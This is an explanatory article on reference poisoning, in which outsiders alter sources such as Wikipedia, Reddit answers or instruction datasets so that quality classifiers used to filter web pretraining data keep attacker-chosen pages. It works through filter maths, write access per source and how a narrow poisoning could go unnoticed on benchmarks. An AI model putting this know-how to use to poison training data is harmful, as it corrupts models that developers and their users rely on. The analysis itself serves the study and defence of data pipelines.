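# Poisoning the reference texts that teach quality classifiers what to keep from the web

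## How a set of good examples decides which web pages are kept

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, most of it from web crawls, which are mass downloads of web pages. Much of this text is poor, such as spam, keyword lists, menus, and broken fragments, so developers filter it before training. Many use a quality classifier, a model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, and drop the pages with low scores. They define good text by giving the classifier a reference set, a fairly small collection of example documents from a source such as Wikipedia, books, or the pages that Reddit users link to.

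Anyone can edit Wikipedia or post a link on Reddit. Reference poisoning means altering or adding to such a source so that a classifier trained on it scores some web text differently. If it works, the attacker changes which pages the filter keeps without having to edit those pages.

### From crawl to training set

Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), too many to sort by hand. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that raw or lightly filtered crawl text tended to be worse than curated collections. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which the paper introduced, the researchers filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. With a filter that strict, fairly small changes in how it ranks pages can determine which ones go into training.

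In this work, "quality" means a page's usefulness for training, as predicted by a classifier. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which ran ten classifiers over a sample of Common Crawl, uses the word this way. The prediction is a proxy for benchmark scores and a poor measure of the page's merit.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer draws equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the raw crawl, labelling the first group positive and the second negative. Nobody has judged the negatives to be bad, and they include good pages. A program turns each document into a list of numbers and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier then gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference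 set. Finally, the developer chooses a keep fraction, say 10%, uses a sample of the crawl to find the score that only the top 10% exceed, and discards every page below it.

For an ideal classifier, theory gives the score exactly. Write *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) for how often a document like *x* turns up in the reference set and *p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*) for how often it turns up in the crawl. With piles of equal size, the best possible classifier assigns

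$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

Text that is equally common in the reference set and the crawl scores 0.5, and text three times as common in the reference set scores 0.75. The ranking therefore follows the ratio of the two frequencies, as Nait Saada and colleagues point out, and a page scores best if it is typical of the reference set and unusual on the web. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true or useful. A kind of text that is very rare in the crawl also needs only a few examples in the reference set to score well, which a poisoner could exploit. Real classifiers only approximate these scores.

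### GPT-3's filter, worked through

The appendix to the GPT-3 paper describes its filter in enough detail to support calculations. The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest models for sorting things into two classes. A hash function assigns each word of a page to one of a fixed number of slots, and the program counts the words in each slot, ignoring their order. Training gives each slot a weight, which is higher the more strongly its words indicate that a page resembles the good examples rather than the raw crawl. To score a page, the program adds up the weighted counts and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

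The positive examples came from WebText (a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to), Wikipedia and a corpus of web books. The negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues also trained GPT-3 directly on the curated collections, with Wikipedia making up 3% of the training mix and an enlarged WebText 22%. An edit to a Wikipedia article could therefore have affected the model both as training text and by influencing which pages the filter kept.

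There was no fixed cut-off. For each page, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the draw exceeded 1 minus the page's score. The function came from the Python library NumPy, whose documentation gives the density as *α*/(*x*+1)<sup>*α*+1</sup> for *x* ≥ 0. This is a shifted version of the distribution that starts at zero. The classical Pareto distribution, as NumPy also explains, starts at one, and with that version every page scoring above zero would have passed. The chance that a draw *X* exceeds a threshold *t* is the area under the density beyond *t*:

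$$P(X>t)=\int_t^{\infty}\frac{\alpha}{(x+1)^{\alpha+1}}\,dx=(1+t)^{-\alpha}$$

Setting *t* = 1 − *s* gives a page with score *s* a keep probability of (2 − *s*)<sup>−*α*</sup>. Brown and colleagues chose *α* = 9.

| Score | Keep probability | Keep probability if the score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 100% |

Even a page with a score of zero had a 1 in 512 chance of being kept, because the developers wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that looked unlike the reference text. They chose the parameter value of 9 to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText.

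How much a rule like this discards depends on the classifier's scores as well as on *α*. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) rebuilt the rule with a different classifier, since OpenAI had released neither its own classifier nor its data. Gao's version discarded 41% of documents at *α* = 1 and 93% at *α* = 8, compared with roughly 98.7% for GPT-3. Gao then trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text filtered at different strengths. On most of the tasks that showed a clear trend, performance rose with stricter filtering up to a point and then fell. Gao suggests this is because the score is only a proxy for quality, so a very strict filter ends up selecting pages for surface features that happen to satisfy the classifier. Poisoning the reference texts would let an attacker choose those features deliberately.

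Other developers use a fixed cut-off. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept the top 10% of pages by score because looser cut-offs gave weaker models. Averaged over 22 tasks, models scored 41.0 with the top 10% of pages, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%. Raising a page's score from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly doubles its chance of being kept under GPT-3's rule. Under a fixed cut-off, the same rise matters only if the cut-off lies between those two scores, in which case the page is kept instead of excluded.

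The fixed cut also keeps the total constant, so every page that gets in displaces another, and only a page's rank matters. If a poisoned classifier raised every page's score slightly without changing the pages' order, a top-10% cut would keep the same pages, but the Pareto rule would keep more pages.

### fastText and perplexity

Li and colleagues built their classifier with fastText, a method that Joulin, Grave and colleagues introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). During training, fastText learns a vector, a short list of numbers, for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The pairs capture a little of the word order. To classify a document, fastText averages its vectors and feeds the average to a linear classifier. With only two classes, this amounts to giving each word or pair a single number for how strongly it points to the reference set, and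 the page's score depends on the average of those numbers. A few words that point strongly either way therefore change a short page's score more than a long one's.

Much of fastText's appeal is its speed. Joulin and colleagues could train it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor, and a filter that has to score billions of pages needs to be fast. It also did best in the comparison by Li and colleagues. On the same 22-task average, with smaller models, text filtered with fastText gave 30.2, against 27.5 without a quality filter. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive, and started from a pool of 200 billion documents. That is only one positive example for every million documents in the original pool, though rules of thumb and the removal of duplicates thinned the pool before fastText scored it.

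Perplexity filtering, which reached 29.0 in that comparison, needs no negative examples at all. In the version by Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, the developer trains a simple language model on Wikipedia, one that predicts each word or word fragment from the four before it, and then measures how well that model predicts a web page. If the page has *N* such units and the model gives the *i*-th of them probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the perplexity is

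$$\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gave every word a probability of one in a hundred would have a perplexity of 100. Low perplexity means the page reads like Wikipedia. Wenzek and colleagues sorted the pages of each language by perplexity into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. Journalism and other well-written text fell in the head. Valid text whose vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums, fell in the tail, so Wenzek and colleagues let users decide whether to drop it. Someone who alters enough of Wikipedia changes which text this model predicts well, so reference poisoning applies here too. However, this method lacks the comparison against the crawl that makes rare text so easy to promote.

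### Three attacks and one attacker

Reference poisoning is easy to confuse with direct planting, which puts harmful text on the web so that it enters the training data itself. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated direct planting in comment sections in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set.

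The quality classifier is an obstacle to direct planting. In that simulation, about half of the pages that reached the classifier passed it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of hidden signals that let dataset owners detect the use of their text, an NVIDIA quality classifier marked all the planted texts as low quality, although the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

An attacker's obvious response to a quality classifier is evasion, which means rewriting a document so that the unaltered classifier accepts it. A spammer could download a public classifier, score drafts of a page with it and keep rewording until one passes the cut-off. Graf and colleagues allow for something like this, since their hypothetical attacker may run published filtering tools while preparing the text.

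Reference poisoning changes the classifier rather than the web pages it scores. Suppose someone adds the typical vocabulary of miracle-cure websites to many Wikipedia articles. A classifier trained on those articles as examples of good text may then score such sites higher, including sites whose owners know nothing about the poisoning. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a pretraining filter and measured which pages it keeps.

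According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy also lists evasion and poisoning separately. In data filtering, one attack can be both, because there are two models to attack. A reworded page that gets past the filter evades the classifier and then poisons the language model trained on it.

The attacker for all three is an outsider. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) assume someone with little skill and little money who can tamper with a small number of web addresses, knows which addresses a dataset draws on because its makers publish them, and has no inside help. Graf and colleagues also rule out access to training code, data and model weights. Under similar assumptions, an attacker who poisons reference texts can edit public sources and may know the published recipe, but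 cannot reach the developer's systems. Developers differ in how much of the recipe they publish. Li and colleagues released their whole pipeline, and they complain that the makers of models such as Llama and Gemma describe their training data only in outline. When a developer publishes only an outline, the attacker has to guess which source supplies the good examples.

The attacker that Carlini and colleagues describe cannot change the labels in a dataset. This hardly matters for an attack on a quality classifier, because the developer labels examples by source, and whatever is sampled from Wikipedia becomes a positive example. It would hinder attacks on many other classifiers, since a lot of known attacks work by flipping labels, according to the review of earlier work in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025). Negative examples are much harder to influence. An attacker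 with 100,000 pages in a crawl the size of August 2026's could expect only about nine of them to appear in a random sample of 200,000 negatives.

According to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, poisoners mostly want either to damage a model's general performance or to produce a specific behaviour on some subset of inputs. Attacks on a quality filter divide in much the same way. An attacker with the narrower goal wants the filter to admit one class of pages, such as sites that push a product or a political claim, and succeeds if it keeps, say, 40% of those pages instead of 5%. The filter's other choices barely change, so a developer who tests it by training a model and running benchmarks would probably notice nothing.

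The broad goal is to shift the whole selection towards worse text, or towards one style or viewpoint. To do that, the attacker has to change the weights of words that are common across the web, and every honest example containing those words counteracts the change. This ought to take a much larger poisoned share, the fraction of the reference set that the attacker controls. Such an attack would also be easier to catch, because developers choose their filters by benchmark scores, which tend to drop when the kept text gets worse overall.

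## Which collections have served as good examples, and who can write to them

To poison a reference set, an attacker has to get text into the reference source, the larger collection the developer samples from. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that people had shared on Reddit, and other developers did much the same for several years. Since 2024, many have turned to question-and-answer text, chat logs, or web pages that a language model has graded. Strangers can add to some of these collections much more easily than to others.

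### Wikipedia, books and shared links

CCNet's perplexity filter uses language models trained only on Wikipedia. Wenzek and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 48 languages and published all of them for reuse. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one, so the same amount of planted text would make up a share about 45 times larger in Gujarati. Text planted there would affect only the filtering of Gujarati pages, because the pipeline scores and divides each language separately.

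*The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte open dataset, followed GPT-3's design with fastText as the classifier. The good examples were at first the entire Pile, and later only OpenWebText2, a public remake of WebText. The Pareto parameter *α* was set to 3, which kept 24% of pages, because that gave the amount of text needed. Reddit users decide which pages enter a collection like this, and the pages' owners control the text.

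For *GLaM* (2021), Google trained a linear classifier on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, then used GPT-3's Pareto rule to sample web pages by their scores. Google used the same classifier for its later PaLM model, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Wikipedia is the only one of these sources that anyone with a browser can edit.

Meta used Wikipedia twice to filter web pages for its first LLaMA models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, first ran the CCNet pipeline, which favours pages that read like Wikipedia articles. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random web pages, and discarded every page it did not class as a reference. Text that passed both filters made up 67% of the training mix. The second filter's good examples are the cited pages, which are outside Wikipedia.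 An editor who adds a citation in effect nominates a page, possibly their own, and the page's owner can rewrite it at any time before the developer downloads it.

*RedPajama* (2024) describes an open dataset that began as an imitation of LLaMA's training data. Its second version, RedPajama-V2, attaches quality scores to each web page and leaves the filtering to users. One score comes from a classifier trained to recognise pages cited by Wikipedia. Another comes from a classifier that imitates PaLM's filter and uses Wikipedia, OpenWebText (a remake of WebText) and books as good examples. For languages other than English, a classifier scores pages by their similarity to Wikipedia articles.

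RedPajama-V2 also compares word frequencies directly. One simple model records how often each word and word pair occurs in a reference collection, and a second records the same for the web text. A page's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it. Since the models treat a page as an unordered bag of words and pairs, this comes to a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_{w}c_w(x)\,\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

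where *c<sub>w</sub>*(*x*) is the number of times the word or pair *w* occurs in page *x*, and *p<sub>w</sub>* and *q<sub>w</sub>* are its frequencies in the reference collection and the web text. The rule comes from DSIR (data selection via importance resampling), a method that samples pages according to this ratio. It is the same ratio that an ideal classifier would rank by, worked out word by word. If a poisoner doubled a word's frequency in the reference collection and left the rest nearly unchanged, each occurrence of that word would add log 2, about 0.69, to a page's score. RedPajama-V2 gives separate scores of this kind for Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books, so a user who distrusts one source can ignore its score.

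### Questions, answers and chat logs

DataComp-LM (DCLM) moved away from encyclopedias and books. Li and colleagues trained its classifier on 200,000 good examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of instructions and responses, mostly written by AI models, for training assistants. The other half came from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, the mixture covers many topics but consists largely of instructions and answers, so the classifier favours web pages written in that style.

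Each Reddit example joins a question to the answer with the highest score from users' votes, or to the longest of the top answers if there is a tie. Li and colleagues kept a question only if it scored at least 0 and had at least three comments, the best of which scored at least 5. These thresholds are low enough that a few votes on a quiet thread could decide which answer becomes a good example. A poisoner would still need many threads, since 1% of the reference set is 2,000 examples.

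For its open Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI kept OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive and added two chat datasets, UltraChat-200k and WildChat-1M (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). UltraChat consists of AI-generated dialogues. WildChat consists of real conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, so the chatbot's users wrote part of the reference set, probably without knowing that it would help to filter the web. For negative examples, the developers sampled 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text.

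Olmo 3's developers also use the scores to decide how many copies of a page to include. They sort web pages into 24 topics, divide each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, then drop the lowest tiers and repeat the highest. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of the text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. There, a poisoner who lifted a page from the bottom tier to the top would take it from zero copies to seven. The page would have to outrank only other pages on its own topic.

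Outside English, developers often take good examples from instruction data written by volunteers. FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered multilingual dataset, uses exam questions from multilingual MMLU and INCLUDE, as well as the Aya collections and OpenAssistant-2, to which volunteers contributed many of the prompts and answers. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps these sources and adds more, including Tagengo, a set of about 75,000 conversations between people and GPT-4 in 74 languages. With so many languages in one dataset, some must have few examples, so a volunteer who contributed steadily in a small language could account for a noticeable share of that language's examples.

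### Web pages that a language model has graded

FineWeb-Edu, an influential 2024 dataset of educational web pages, takes its good examples from the crawl. Its developers had Llama 3 grade roughly 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small regression model to predict the grades, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). They used this model to score the rest of the crawl and kept pages with a predicted grade of at least 3. Meta and Microsoft had already used similar classifiers for Llama 3 and Phi-3, but did not release the filtered data. NVIDIA also used language models' grades to train classifiers for Nemotron-CC, which combines three classifiers and sorts pages into five tiers, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*.

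A planted page must now receive a high grade as well as be sampled. But the attacker no longer needs access to any particular site, because any page on the open web could be sampled.

IBM's *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses DCLM's published classifier alongside one of its own, both built with fastText. Of the good examples for its own classifier, 190,000 are documents from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by the language model Mixtral. The other 10,000, or 5%, are pages from the open web. The team had a larger version of Mixtral grade 600,000 web pages from 1 to 5, then chose the 10,000 at random from those graded 4 or 5 and took the negative examples from those graded 1 or 2. Most recipes use random web text as negatives, but here a planted page graded 3 would be in neither set and would have no influence on the classifier.

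Smaller projects have adapted the grading method to their own languages. For the German model ELMOD, *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that Mistral-Small graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 and a regression model learned to predict the grades. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish project that started with only about 6,000 graded pages. A fastText classifier trained on those grades reached 54% accuracy. BERT, a larger kind of language model, matched the exact grade 70.7% of the time but could process only about 97 documents a second. The developers therefore used BERT to make about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions and trained a new fastText classifier on them. The new classifier agreed with BERT on 94.4% of unseen documents and ran about 90 times faster.

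In that chain, about 80 later decisions depend on each original grade. Anyone who could corrupt 60 of the first 6,000 pages would poison 1% of them. It is hard to guess how much this would affect the final classifier, because BERT might smooth over a few odd examples or generalise from them.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the newest public recipes. Beam is an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, released in November 2026. Its developers first tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages hand-picked as clearly good or bad. The chance of ranking a random good page above a random bad one was 0.65 for DCLM's classifier and 0.52 for FineWeb-Edu's, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

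The developers then built their own classifier. An unnamed language model followed a handwritten prompt to label several hundred thousand pages as keep or discard, and a small classifier trained on those labels scored 0.91 on the same test. In experiments with smaller models, a training set ranked with this classifier was also 1.35 times as compute-efficient as one ranked with DCLM's, when measured on general web text.

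Beam's pool held 97 billion web documents after exact duplicates were removed. If the developers had drawn 300,000 of them uniformly at random for labelling, someone with 100,000 pages online could have expected about 0.3 of a page in the sample. The actual draw favoured rare document formats and pages that an older internal classifier had given middling or high scores, so an attacker who knew this could improve their odds. Even so, a labelled sample of a huge crawl looks much harder to poison than a Reddit forum or a small Wikipedia.

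### What developers keep private

Most of these recipes come from open projects, but the developers of many leading models disclose far less. Emami Gohari and colleagues noted in early 2025 that the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral had released the models for anyone to download but kept the training data private and shared little about how they made it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no comparable recipe for their current models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they reuse any of the public classifiers.

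### Sources and write access compared

The last column of the table below lists people who could add text before the developers took their copy. Because that copy is fixed, later edits to the source don't affect the classifier.

| Filter | Reference source | How developers chose the examples | Fixed or refreshed | Who could add text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet (2019) | Wikipedia in 48 languages | One language model per Wikipedia | Fixed published models, with code for retraining | Any Wikipedia editor |
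| The Pile (2021) | OpenWebText2 | That collection alone, after a trial with the whole Pile | Fixed public dataset | Reddit users who shared links, owners of the linked pages |
| GLaM (2021) and PaLM | Wikipedia, books, selected websites | A curated mixture | Private copy, one classifier for both models | Wikipedia editors, authors and publishers, site owners |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Cited pages against random pages | Private copy | Editors who add citations, owners of the cited pages |
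| RedPajama-V2 (2024) | Wikipedia, pages it cites, OpenWebText, books | A separate score for each source or mixture | Fixed published scores | As for the sources above |
| DCLM (2024) | OpenHermes 2.5, ExplainLikeImFive | 100,000 instructions, the rest questions with top-voted answers | Fixed published classifier | Compilers of OpenHermes and its source data, Reddit posters and voters |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Web pages | Llama 3 graded about 450,000 | Fixed published classifier, applied to newer crawls | Anyone with a website, if the page was sampled and graded well |
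| GneissWeb (2025) | DCLM's sources, Cosmopedia, web pages | 190,000 synthetic texts and 10,000 high-graded pages, plus DCLM's classifier | Fixed | As for DCLM, and site owners for 5% of the new examples |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DCLM's sources, UltraChat, WildChat | DCLM's types of example plus two chat datasets | Newly trained on fixed datasets, then published | As for DCLM, and people who chatted with WildChat's bot |
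| FineWeb2-HQ | Aya, OpenAssistant-2, exam questions | Instruction and exam data in many languages | Fixed public datasets | Volunteers, exam writers |
| MoganBert-TR (2026) | Turkish web pages | A language model graded about 6,000 | New labels for this model | Site owners, subject to sampling and grading |
| Beam (2026) | Web pages | A language model labelled several hundred thousand | New labels for this model | Site owners, subject to sampling and grading |

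### Old copies close one route and preserve earlier poison

None of these recipes refreshes its examples continuously. Text passes from a live source into a snapshot, then into a reference set, and finally into the weights of a classifier, becoming harder to change at each step. A post on ExplainLikeImFive today cannot alter the classifier that Li and colleagues published in 2024. An attacker who wants to influence that classifier's choices now has to use evasion or replace the published file.

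The same classifier may keep sorting new pages for years. EngGPT2's developers took FineWeb-Edu pages from crawls between 2021 and 2025, but the Llama 3 grades used to train the classifier covered only pages from a single crawl in early 2024. Developers use old copies of other sources too. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, was trained on Wikipedia text with a cut-off of March 2023.

Correcting a source does not correct copies already made. Suppose someone plants text in a Wikipedia article on Monday, a developer's snapshot captures it on Tuesday, and volunteers delete it on Wednesday. Any reference set built from that snapshot can still contain the planted text. The text had to survive for only a day, and the attack could happen years before anyone trains the classifier.

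Poisoned text also becomes harder to look for over time. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild PaLM's filter from public material. The intended books collection, from the first RedPajama dataset, was no longer available, so the rebuild used books from Project Gutenberg instead. If a reference collection disappears while its classifier is still in use, nobody can search the original examples for poison, and an auditor would have to infer it from the classifier's scores.

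A poisoner gets another chance whenever a developer trains a new classifier on fresh material. The Olmo 3 and Beam teams both did so within about a year of each other, one to add chat data and the other because the public classifiers agreed poorly with its own judgements. Developers also need new classifiers for new languages and subjects. If a classifier's training examples come from a live source, an attacker needs to tamper with that source just before the developer copies it, and outsiders seldom know when that will be.

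### One classifier, many datasets

Training a classifier takes work, so developers often download one. Its reference set then affects datasets whose makers never saw the examples in it. For instance, the reference set for DCLM's classifier includes old Reddit answers and OpenHermes instructions. That classifier forms part of GneissWeb's filter, and Common Crawl distributes labels marking which of its pages the filter kept. Someone who selects pages by those labels relies in part on DCLM's examples, even without running a quality classifier.

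English quality classifiers are now reused to filter text in other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) wanted filters for over 100 languages without collecting good examples in each. They took a random 0.1% of the web text in 100 languages, about 5 million documents, and had a language model translate it into English. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers scored the translations. The researchers then trained one small neural network per English classifier to predict its scores from the original text, adding about a million English pages. They kept the top 10% of pages in each language and released the new classifiers.

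The English criteria carried over well to other languages. A version that Sabolčec and colleagues trained only on English pages selected better multilingual training data than a pipeline without a quality classifier. The adapted classifiers also followed the original scoring criteria in languages absent from their training data. If poisoned examples had given DCLM's classifier a broad preference, say for a certain style of medical advice, that preference might well spread to other languages too. A trick that depends on particular English words seems less likely to carry over, because the new networks work from a numerical summary of a page's meaning and the translations vary. Both predictions are conjecture, since Sabolčec and colleagues did not test a poisoned classifier.

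There is better evidence that accidental flaws spread through reuse. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* found that DCLM's classifier gives a typical non-English website a score of 0.29 and a typical English one 0.0005. Li and colleagues built the classifier to filter English text, where this bias hardly matters, but a developer who applied it to a mixed-language crawl without first separating the languages would keep far too many non-English pages. Sabolčec and colleagues used it to score only original or translated English text, so the bias should not have entered the scores used to train their new networks. A gap this large is easy to spot once someone compares languages, but a poisoner with a narrow aim would try to raise the scores of only a small class of pages, which a user of the downloaded classifier would have little reason to check.

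Developers can also reuse a classifier's training examples without reusing the classifier. Ettinger and colleagues trained a new classifier for Olmo 3 but kept both of DCLM's sources of examples. Any poison in the shared examples would carry over in diluted form, since doubling the size of a reference set with clean text halves the poisoned share. Borrowing only the method is safer in this respect. The ELMOD and MoganBert-TR developers applied FineWeb-Edu's grading procedure to their own sample of pages, so poisoned pages in FineWeb-Edu's sample would not have reached their examples.

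## How much the kept text changes when the examples change

Developers have used very different collections as good examples, and several research groups have measured how a filter's choices change with the collection. None of these experiments involved an attacker, and in most, the researchers replaced the whole reference set with another unpoisoned one. A poisoner could alter only a small share of the set, but would choose the new text to push the classifier in a particular direction.

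### Some reference sets produce better models

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they tried several reference sets before choosing one for DCLM. They trained four fastText classifiers with the same kind of negative examples but different positive ones. They then kept the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on each selection. In the table below, the two task averages are scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

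| Reference set | Average of 22 tasks | Average of 53 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 19.1 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 18.7 | 25.0 |

Switching the reference texts from instructions and Reddit answers to Wikipedia lowered the 22-task average by 5.3 points, while doubling the keep fraction to 20% lowered it by only 2.3. Li and colleagues could not explore how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the one-point gap between Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 may be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the 5.3-point drop.

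Two of the four classifiers, those for Wikipedia and OpenWebText2, may have made the training text worse. Both led to lower scores than the 36.9 reached by a model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a public dataset whose makers used simple rules and removed duplicates but did not rank pages with a quality classifier. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues ran their classifiers on their own rebuild of RefinedWeb.

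The best reference set also depends on the benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues compared five sets using models with 350 million parameters and found that none came first on every benchmark, although OpenHermes with ExplainLikeImFive did well throughout. A developer who checks a filter on only a few benchmarks could therefore miss a change in the examples that mostly affects subjects those benchmarks don't cover.

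These differences might shrink or disappear in the largest training runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines training with plentiful computing power and scarce text, where every discarded page is a loss. It argues that filters that help at small scale may eventually do worse than no filter at all. If developers stopped filtering by quality, reference poisoning would have no effect, but they have not stopped yet. Beam's developers, for example, still ranked their pages with a classifier.

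### Each reference set favours different pages

Benchmark scores show that the selections differed, but not which pages they contained. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked at the pages themselves in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page and took one other page at random from each. They used the "about" pages to sort the sites into 50 topics and, where an individual ran the site, to extract the person's occupation.

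They then trained four classifiers of the GPT-3 type, changing only the source of the positive text. All four used the same negative examples, about 300 million words or word-like units of raw Common Crawl, and a similar amount of positive text. The table shows, for each of four topics, the share of pages that scored in each classifier's top 10%. If a classifier's scores didn't depend on topic, that share would be about 10% for every topic.

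| Topic of the website | Trained on Reddit-linked pages | Trained on pages Wikipedia cites | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and media | 32% | 28% | 17% | 27% |
| Writing and books | 20% | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| Film production | 16% | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Research and universities | 16% | 22% | 26% | 22% |

The occupations follow a similar pattern. The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 43% of pages from game developers' sites and 34% from software engineers' sites. The classifier trained on Wikipedia kept the highest shares from the sites of people who might have a Wikipedia article, with 35% for laureates and 33% for sopranos.

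Out of every 100 news pages, the Reddit-linked classifier kept 32 and the Wikipedia classifier kept 17, so the Wikipedia classifier must have dropped at least 15 of those 32. Replacing one respectable reference set with another therefore changed the decision on at least 15% of the same, unaltered news pages. The true figure could be as high as 49%, if the two classifiers kept none of the same pages.

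The classifier trained on Wikipedia articles and the one trained on cited pages treated news sites quite differently, so an attacker who adds text to articles may get different results from one who adds citations.

The scoring method also affects which pages are kept. Lucy and colleagues scored the same pages with CCNet's perplexity model, which is trained on Wikipedia as well. Across the 50 topics, its average scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier, where 1 would mean an identical order. The perplexity filter kept 24% of pages from legal websites, its highest rate for any topic, while the classifier kept 18%. An attacker who knew that a developer used Wikipedia, but not how, would have trouble predicting the effect of an edit.

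The four classifiers agreed more about some of the pages to reject. Each put between 18% and 21% of pages from websites about homes into its bottom tenth, about twice the average rate. For home inspectors' own sites, the range was 20% to 33%. A small change in the examples would rarely lift pages ranked this low past a strict cut-off.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, compared which documents two filters discard, though neither filter uses an outside reference set. One discards documents whose perplexity is far from the median, and the other discards documents whose average word frequency is far from the median. Both were built to catch the same kind of noise, but when each discarded 10% of a sample of 600,000 documents, nearly half of the documents discarded by one were also discarded by the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

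Seo and colleagues' filter takes its standard for what is normal from the same text it filters. They mixed Chinese text into an English collection. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English, the filter rejected nearly all of it, and it began to accept Chinese only at much larger shares. Such a filter would be hard to poison, but a classifier that compares a reference set with the crawl should be easier to influence with rare text.

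### Classifiers learn topic, style and length

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used one fixed classifier to score different texts. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a books collection as positive examples and 240 million words of Common Crawl as negative examples. The classifier was 91.7% accurate at telling the two classes apart on held-out text.

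They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. The articles belong to one genre but cover many subjects, and they come from places with census data. The researchers used regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

Topic had the largest effect. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 0.25 higher. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, a score increase from 0.30 to 0.65 would raise a page's chance of being kept from 0.8% to 6.7%. The likely reason for the topic effect is that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText, the reference set, supply 75% of its documents, and large news outlets such as the BBC and the Guardian supply the most.

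Doubling an article's length also raised its score by 0.09, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 0.05. The school's location had a smaller effect. Articles from an entirely rural county would score 0.07 lower on average than those from an entirely urban one, and doubling local home values added 0.01. All the school and neighbourhood features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

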